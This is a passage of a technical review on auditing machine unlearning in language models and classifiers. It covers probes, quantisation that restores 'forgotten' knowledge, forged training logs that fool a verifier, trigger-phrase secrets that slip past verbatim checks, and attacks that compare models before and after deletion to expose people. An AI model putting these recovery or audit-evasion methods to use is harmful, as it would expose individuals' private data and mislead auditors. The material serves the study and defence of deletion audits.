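A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret as an amount of information, and it doesn't show whether the information was there before unlearning. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare the model before and after. They split what the old model's activations reveal about membership of the forget set into two parts:

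information in the old model = information only the old model has + information both models share

They count the part that only the old model has as unlearned, and the shared part as residual knowledge. To estimate the shared part, they fit one probe to each model's last hidden layer and push the two probes to give the same predictions:

residual knowledge = uncertainty before using the probes − average uncertainty left afterwards

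If half the examples belong to the forget set, the uncertainty about membership starts at one bit. If the two agreeing probes leave 0.59 bits of uncertainty, the residual is 0.41 bits. A probe that was equally confident about every example would have to be right about 86% of the time for a residual of 0.41 bits, and about 66% of the time for 0.08 bits.

On a set of invented author biographies, gradient ascent left 0.39 to 0.45 bits in three language models with between 7 and 9 billion weights. The best method left 0.07 to 0.09 bits, and retraining left only 0.002 to 0.003. The retrained models were needed to show that zero is nearly the right target here. Because the estimate is a lower bound, a high value is a warning, but a low value does not guarantee that little information remains. The audit covered five fine-tuning methods and none that use dampening, pruning or editing.

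The researchers then tried to reverse the unlearning by fine-tuning on a few harmless examples. Across models, datasets and methods, residual knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.71 with the success of this attack, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a strong membership inference test.

However, the measure may not predict every kind of recovery. In the audit, RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on the forget set, left the least residual knowledge, about a third as much as a preference-based method. But in Yang and colleagues' experiment on Llama 3.2, a model unlearned with RMU recovered 53% of the held-out answers after retraining on a tenth of the forget set, while one unlearned with the preference-based method recovered 18%. The two studies used different models and data, so this is a reason for caution about the measure but doesn't refute it.

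### When rounding the weights undoes the change

Developers often store a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, which they call quantisation. This can undo unlearning without any training at all. In a simple version, the program divides each weight by a step size, rounds the result and multiplies it back:

rounded weight = Δ × round(weight / Δ), with Δ = (largest weight) / 2^(N−1)

N is the number of bits for each weight. If the largest weight is 0.8 and N is 4, the step Δ is 0.1. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. Both values round to 0.3, so the change disappears. With 8 bits, the step is 0.00625 and the two values stay distinct.

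In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested fine-tuning methods on news articles and the Harry Potter books. Methods with a term to protect other abilities left an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to remove. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised this to 83%. These methods use very small learning rates to avoid damaging the model, so their changes to the weights are often smaller than a rounding step.

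Work from 2026 confirms that rounding a model's weights can restore unlearned knowledge, but shows that this depends on the set-up. *DurableUn* (2026) found strong recovery at 4 bits and none at 8 when the developer had unlearned by training a small add-on to a compressed model. Rounding had a different effect after the add-on was merged into the weights. Barros (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, used such add-ons to make the changes large enough to survive rounding. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) concentrates the changes in a few layers for the same purpose. With the method in *KUDA* (2026), rounding to 4 or 8 bits caused no consistent recovery. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that, at 4 bits, a score for knowledge of the deleted news articles rose by 9.4 points to 28.8, while the corresponding score for books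 fell.

None of these experiments covers the three families of weight-level methods, but the arithmetic suggests what to expect. A weight pruned to zero stays at zero after rounding. SSD makes large changes to the weights it selects, and in the example above, a weight it shrinks from 0.8 to 0.032 would round to zero. Rounding could therefore turn dampening into pruning, but it would not restore the old weight. Rounding may be more likely to undo edits by ROME and MEMIT, because they can spread a correction across a whole matrix as small changes to many weights.

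Low accuracy on the forget set after the weights are rounded is not strong evidence of removal. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes a 6-billion-weight model whose accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to zero after gradient ascent. Rounding the weights to 4 bits left accuracy at zero, but relearning restored it to 78.2%.

Private details can also survive in ways that rounding doesn't reveal. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trained a model on invented people's birth years, blood types, postcodes and insurance numbers, then tried to remove some of them. Rounding recovered little, but unlearning had distorted the model's scores for possible answers in a recognisable way. After one unlearning method, an auditor with full access to those scores recovered up to 97% of the postcodes, even though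 the model's ordinary replies to the same questions were nonsense.

### Can a trace that only a probe finds do harm?

A pattern of activations that never reaches the output may be harmless, and some evidence supports this. When Rupa and Andy removed the direction that their probe used at one layer of Pythia, the probe's advantage there fell from 64 to 16 percentage points, but the model still recited the text, and its tokens became at most 11% less probable. The probe had therefore found something other than the mechanism that produces the text, and such a trace may not help anyone recover the text.

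Quick relearning isn't always dangerous. An attacker who trains a network on poisoned images could plant a new backdoor even if no trace of the old one remained, and someone who trains a model on a deleted passage already has the passage. In these cases, quick relearning is evidence that a trace remains, but it gives the attacker little they didn't already have.

The reply fails when the trace contains something the attacker doesn't know, such as whether a patient's scan was in the training data. In the postcode study, the trace contained the private information itself, since nobody could guess random postcodes 97% of the time. The same would be true if training on a few leaked records brought back other people's records. Yang and colleagues' higher recovery rates and the correlation between residual knowledge and successful attacks suggest this may happen, but neither result comes from a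 dampened, pruned or edited model.

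## What a test can and cannot prove

If a probe or an attack finds a trace of deleted data that a retrained model lacks, the deletion was incomplete. Finding no trace proves much less, partly because the attack may have been too weak. Some limits on what a test can prove would remain even with unlimited computing power.

### The same weights from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, consider a dishonest developer who wants to convince a verifier that a model doesn't depend on some record, without changing the model. The developer hands over a training log that lists the weights saved during training and the batch of examples used at each step. The verifier repeats the steps and checks that each one ends close to the next saved weights. The verifier has to allow small differences because rounding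 varies between machines.

The developer can forge a log of the batches used in training because each training step depends only on the batch's average gradient. Suppose one batch contains a patient's record and one other example, with gradients of 3 and −1 for some weight, which average to 1. Two other examples with gradients of 0.5 and 1.5 have the same average, so they would move the weight by the same amount. For a real network, the developer tries many random batches from the retain set until one has an average gradient close enough for all the weights, then lists that batch in place of the one with the patient's record. The finished log shows a plausible way to reach the same weights without the record.

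Thudi and colleagues report that such forgery is feasible for standard models and datasets. They conclude that nobody can prove unlearning from the final weights, and that unlearning is well defined only as a procedure. To make a credible claim, a developer would need to use a procedure known to remove a record's effect and provide evidence of having carried it out correctly.

The argument doesn't show that the unchanged model is harmless. The developer chooses the substitute batches by comparing them with gradients that include the patient's record, so the record still determines where the forged run ends. Ordinary retraining could reach the same weights, but might be extremely unlikely to. The definition of ε that Sarmasarkar and colleagues audit avoids much of this problem by comparing how probable each outcome is. But those probabilities depend on the procedure, and nobody can determine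 them from a single set of weights, so the main conclusion still holds.

Confirming that a developer ran a dampening, pruning or editing method does not establish that the method worked. A developer can keep accurate logs of running selective synaptic dampening (SSD) with particular settings, and an auditor can confirm them. But nobody has proved that SSD removes a training record's influence, so the logs would show only that the developer ran it.

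### The same outputs from different weights

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no score based only on a model's outputs can show that its hidden layers have lost the data. Take the original model, whose last hidden layer computes the features h_old, and any other model whose outputs look right, perhaps one retrained without the forget set. The second model computes the features h_new, multiplies them by weights V and adds a constant b. Now build a wider model that computes both sets of features but gives the old ones zero weight:

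output = V × h_new + 0 × h_old + b

If the new features are 2 and 1, with weights 3 and −1, they contribute 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5 to the output. Adding old features of 7 and 4 with zero weights doesn't change the output for this or any other input. Accuracy, U-LiRA and any comparison with a retrained model's outputs must therefore give the same result with or without the old features. But a probe on the wider model's last hidden layer can still recover anything that a probe could recover from the old features alone.

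This proof only shows what is possible. SSD doesn't attach a copy of the old network to the new one, and a user limited to queries couldn't reach such a copy anyway. The proof also assumes the developer can add hidden features. For a linear classifier with d known features, by contrast, the outputs on d suitably chosen inputs determine every weight.

Ordinary methods can still produce milder versions of the problem. For example, the backdoor edit nearly eliminated an attack at the output, but a few training steps restored the attack. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment on forgetting the digit 3, almost all of the 14 methods cut accuracy on that digit to 0.6% or less, so only the probes could distinguish them.

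A probe has a similar limit because it tests only the layer it reads. After one edit in the same experiment, a linear probe explained 1.4% of the variation in whether an image belonged to the forgotten class, but one layer later it explained 46%. The later layer probably turned differences that a linear probe can't use into ones that it can.

Most output tests also use only a few inputs. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2025) found in *The Unseen Threat* that an unlearned model may still recognise slightly altered versions of deleted examples even when a retrained model does not. A test that uses only the original examples would miss this.

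### When tests disagree

*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) compares two common ways of testing language models. Loss-based tests, which include many membership inference attacks, measure the probability the model assigns to each token of a known document. Extraction tests check whether someone who doesn't know the text can get the model to produce it. Che and colleagues prove that a model's result on one kind of test places no limit on its result on the other.

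Suppose a secret has four tokens, and the model's predictions narrow each one to four equally likely options. The model assigns the secret a much higher probability than a model that never saw it would, so a loss-based test flags it. But 256 strings (4 × 4 × 4 × 4) are equally probable, so a list of 16 guesses has only a 1 in 16 chance of including the secret. Che and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 410 million weights on data designed to produce this pattern. A loss-based detector separated the secrets from unseen text perfectly, while lists of 16 guesses recovered one secret out of 16. It is unknown whether ordinary training data ever produces this pattern.

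For the opposite case, they fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with about 1.5 billion weights on real text and on documents in which a special trigger phrase came before the secret. Prompting with the trigger phrase produced the secret in at least 98% of attempts, while prompting with the opening words of the secret's own document, which was not in the training data, never produced it.

Common membership tests detected long secrets more reliably than short ones. With one or two tokens, the best of five such tests detected between 8% and 23% of the secrets at a 5% false alarm rate. With 16 tokens, it detected at least 94%. LiRA, which uses shadow models, separated the secrets from unseen text perfectly at every length. For these models, then, the weakness is limited to simpler tests on short secrets.

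Che and colleagues defeated LiRA with a different design. They left a model unchanged and added a lookup to the software around it. The lookup returned the secret whenever someone entered the trigger phrase. This matters to an auditor of a company's whole service, but it doesn't show that LiRA can miss a secret in the weights, because the weights contained none.

They then tried to remove two secrets from the fine-tuned models, one behind a trigger phrase and one inserted directly. They used two fine-tuning methods, NPO and gradient difference, and continued until a check for verbatim repetition reported both secrets as forgotten. Before unlearning, the direct secret came back in 92% of attempts on Pythia and 83% on Qwen. Afterwards, the results were:

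| Model and method | Secret behind the trigger recovered | Direct secret recovered | Perplexity on retained text, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, NPO | 81% | 2% | 22.5, 28.4 |
| Pythia, gradient difference | 100% | 4% | 22.5, 42.8 |
| Qwen, NPO | 100% | 12% | 21.3, 21.8 |
| Qwen, gradient difference | 100% | 8% | 21.3, 60.2 |

All four models passed the check because it did not include the trigger phrase. But the documents with the trigger were still in the retain set, so a retrained model would also have learned the secret. The experiment is therefore evidence against using such a check to certify that a string is unrecoverable, but it provides little evidence about whether the methods removed the influence of the forget set.

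Extraction tests can also raise false alarms, because some secrets are easy to guess. For a model trained with differential privacy, leaving out the usual small allowance, Che and colleagues use the bound

chance of extraction ≤ e^ε × (chance of guessing the secret without the model)

With ε = 4, e^ε is about 55, so to keep extraction below 10%, the chance of guessing a secret must be no more than about 1 in 546. In a test with ε = 4, guessing alone reproduced 32% of the planted secrets that were easier to guess than this and none of the 39 harder ones. An auditor who plants test secrets should therefore use long random strings.

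### Comparing the old and new models

Even a perfect deletion can expose the person who asked for it. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who can query a classifier before and after a deletion. Suppose the classifier gave a patient's scan a probability of 95% before the deletion and 80% after, while similar scans stayed at 80%. The drop suggests that the developer removed that patient's record.

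To learn what such a drop looks like, the attacker trains a shadow model on similar data, deletes one example at a time and records the probabilities before and after each deletion. The attacker also records them for examples that were never in the data, then trains a second classifier to tell the two groups apart. Giving this classifier the difference between the before and after probabilities worked best on models that generalised well, while giving it both sets worked best on overfitted ones.

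The attack can reveal that a person's data was used in training even when an attacker could not tell this from the original model alone. On a decision tree that generalised well, ordinary membership inference had an AUC of about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The AUC rose to 0.89 when the attacker had both versions of the model.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' exact method shows why equality with retraining doesn't help. When their classifier deletes one record, its weights change by

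new weights − old weights = A⁻¹ × φ × (prediction − label)

Here φ is the list of the record's features, and the matrix A summarises the remaining data. The change points almost directly at the deleted record. In one test, U-LiRA identified single deletions with an AUC of 0.9998. For batches of 250, in which many such changes add up, the AUC was 0.953. It ranged from 0.89 to 0.98 on other datasets and features. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the attack found 11% to 36% of the deleted records. The researchers had deliberately overfitted these small classifiers to ensure there was something to leak, so a well-trained model might reveal less.

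People whose data is retained are also at risk. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) ran an existing membership attack on ResNet-18 before and after retraining. The share of retained CIFAR-10 images that the attack identified as training data rose from 80.3% to 90.9%. This increase alone is weak evidence, because an attack that labelled every image as training data would also score higher.

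Their own attack is more convincing because it has to sort images into three groups: deleted, retained and never seen. It does this using the model's probabilities before and after unlearning. On TinyImageNet, with SISA as the unlearning method, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with a third for guessing. It also worked when the attacker's shadow models had a different design from the target model or used a different unlearning method.

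A company can reduce the risk by returning only the predicted label. Chen and colleagues found that this worked, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that it helped on CIFAR-10 and not on CIFAR-100. Chen and colleagues also found that differential privacy and making the probabilities less extreme helped, while returning only the highest probability did not. Fu and colleagues got the best balance between privacy and accuracy from dropout.

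Limiting the outputs can't help once the weights are public. Someone with a network's weights from before and after dampening could list those that SSD shrank, list those that matter most to a suspected record, and check whether the two lists match. None of these three studies tried this, but it would be a natural test of SSD.

### What an auditor can ask for

The law leaves the choice of evidence open. Gulati and Wunder (2026) point out in *Deletion You Can Check* that Article 17 of the GDPR gives grounds for erasure but doesn't define how to test a trained model for what remains. European authorities can inspect AI systems and fine their operators, according to *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026). The law firm CMS also lists an order to retrain an unlawfully built model among regulators' options. Such an order requires a specific procedure, an approach that Thudi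 and colleagues' argument supports, and running SSD would not fulfil it.

An auditor could start by asking for the weights before and after unlearning, the forget set, the program and its settings. SSD would be unusually easy to check from these records, since rerunning it takes minutes and involves no further training. Records of full retraining are harder to trust because a developer can forge them. Secure hardware or cryptographic proofs can offer stronger evidence that a program ran as stated.

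The developer should also state which attackers the deletion is meant to withstand. Gulati and Wunder distinguish testers who see only the new model's outputs, those who can compare the new model with the old one, and those who also have the weights and gradients. Passing a test at one level is little evidence that the deletion would withstand an attacker with more access.

Before using a test to judge any method, an auditor should try it on a retrained model. Gulati and Wunder fine-tuned two small language models and compared the deleted passages with passages that a benchmark labelled "unseen". On a set of book passages, a retrained Qwen model had an AUC of 0.257, when it should have scored about 0.5. The "unseen" label referred to the model's original training rather than the fine-tuning, so the two groups differed for reasons unrelated to deletion. When they instead compared the deleted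 passages with others from the same source that had stayed out of the fine-tuning, the AUC was 0.523.

They then require each model to pass several tests at once. The membership AUC must lie between 0.45 and 0.55, and perplexity may rise by no more than 10%. The third test compares the change in loss with the change that retraining would cause:

shift = (loss after unlearning − original loss) / (loss after retraining − original loss)

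The shift is the change in loss from unlearning divided by the change from retraining. If the original loss on the forget set is 2.0, retraining raises it to 2.4 and unlearning raises it to 2.3, then the shift is 0.75. To pass, a method needs a shift of at least 0.5 on the forget set, and its change in loss on the retain set may be at most a fifth of the change that retraining causes on the forget set. On scientific papers, where the membership test had worked properly for a retrained Llama model, none of the versions of three fine-tuning methods passed every check. The membership test alone would have accepted some badly damaged models. The thresholds are practical choices that have not been proven correct, and the audit did not cover dampening, pruning or editing.

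Adding more tests also makes an honest developer more likely to fail. If each of ten independent tests wrongly fails a compliant model 5% of the time, and one failure is enough, about 40% of compliant models will fail. An auditor therefore needs to fix the tests and the overall false alarm rate in advance.

Audits can themselves leak private data. Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026), in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, consider an auditor who may only query the model and wants to catch a developer who carried out just part of the deletion. For models with a bowl-shaped loss, they prove that the auditor's advantage in guessing whether a particular retained record was in the data is at least

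min(κ, 1) × (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

minus some error terms. The factor κ is large when the record affects the model in much the same way as the forget set does. For the most exposed record, with up to a tenth of the data deleted, it was about 0.2. An auditor with 5% of each kind of error would then gain an advantage of at least 0.18, where 0 is guessing and 1 is certainty. Most records had a κ close to zero, and it fell as the forget set grew. Experiments with deep networks showed a similar trade-off, though the proof doesn't cover them. The cost matters less if the auditor is a regulator who may inspect the training data anyway. Either way, an audit should test retained records as well as deleted ones, as Gu and colleagues did.

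The people who asked for deletion could also check it themselves. With the method in *TAPE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a user queries the model before and after deletion, then tries to reconstruct the deleted examples from the difference in its outputs. A close reconstruction counts as evidence that a lot was removed, but it doesn't show how much is left. An attacker could also use the same difference to identify the deleted data.

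*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) uses extra training to widen the difference between deleted and retained examples so that an auditor can see it, and a filter to hide it from the public. The difference shows that the developer treated the deleted examples specially, but doesn't prove that the model has lost them. The filter gives no protection if the weights become public.

A developer may have little reason to unlearn thoroughly by choice, since doing so tends to reduce accuracy. Lin and colleagues say that Everalbum and Clearview AI kept personal data after people had asked for it to be deleted. They model enforcement as a game in which the developer chooses how strictly to unlearn, measured by ε, and the auditor chooses how often to inspect. In the model, announcing the inspection policy in advance is more cost-effective than keeping it secret, because the developer adjusts to it.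 The auditor can even inspect less often as deletion requests increase, because the developer then unlearns less thoroughly and is easier to catch.

These results assume a certified method with an ε that the developer can set and the auditor can test for. Dampening, pruning and editing have no such guarantee, so a regulator could not enforce a promised ε for them this way.
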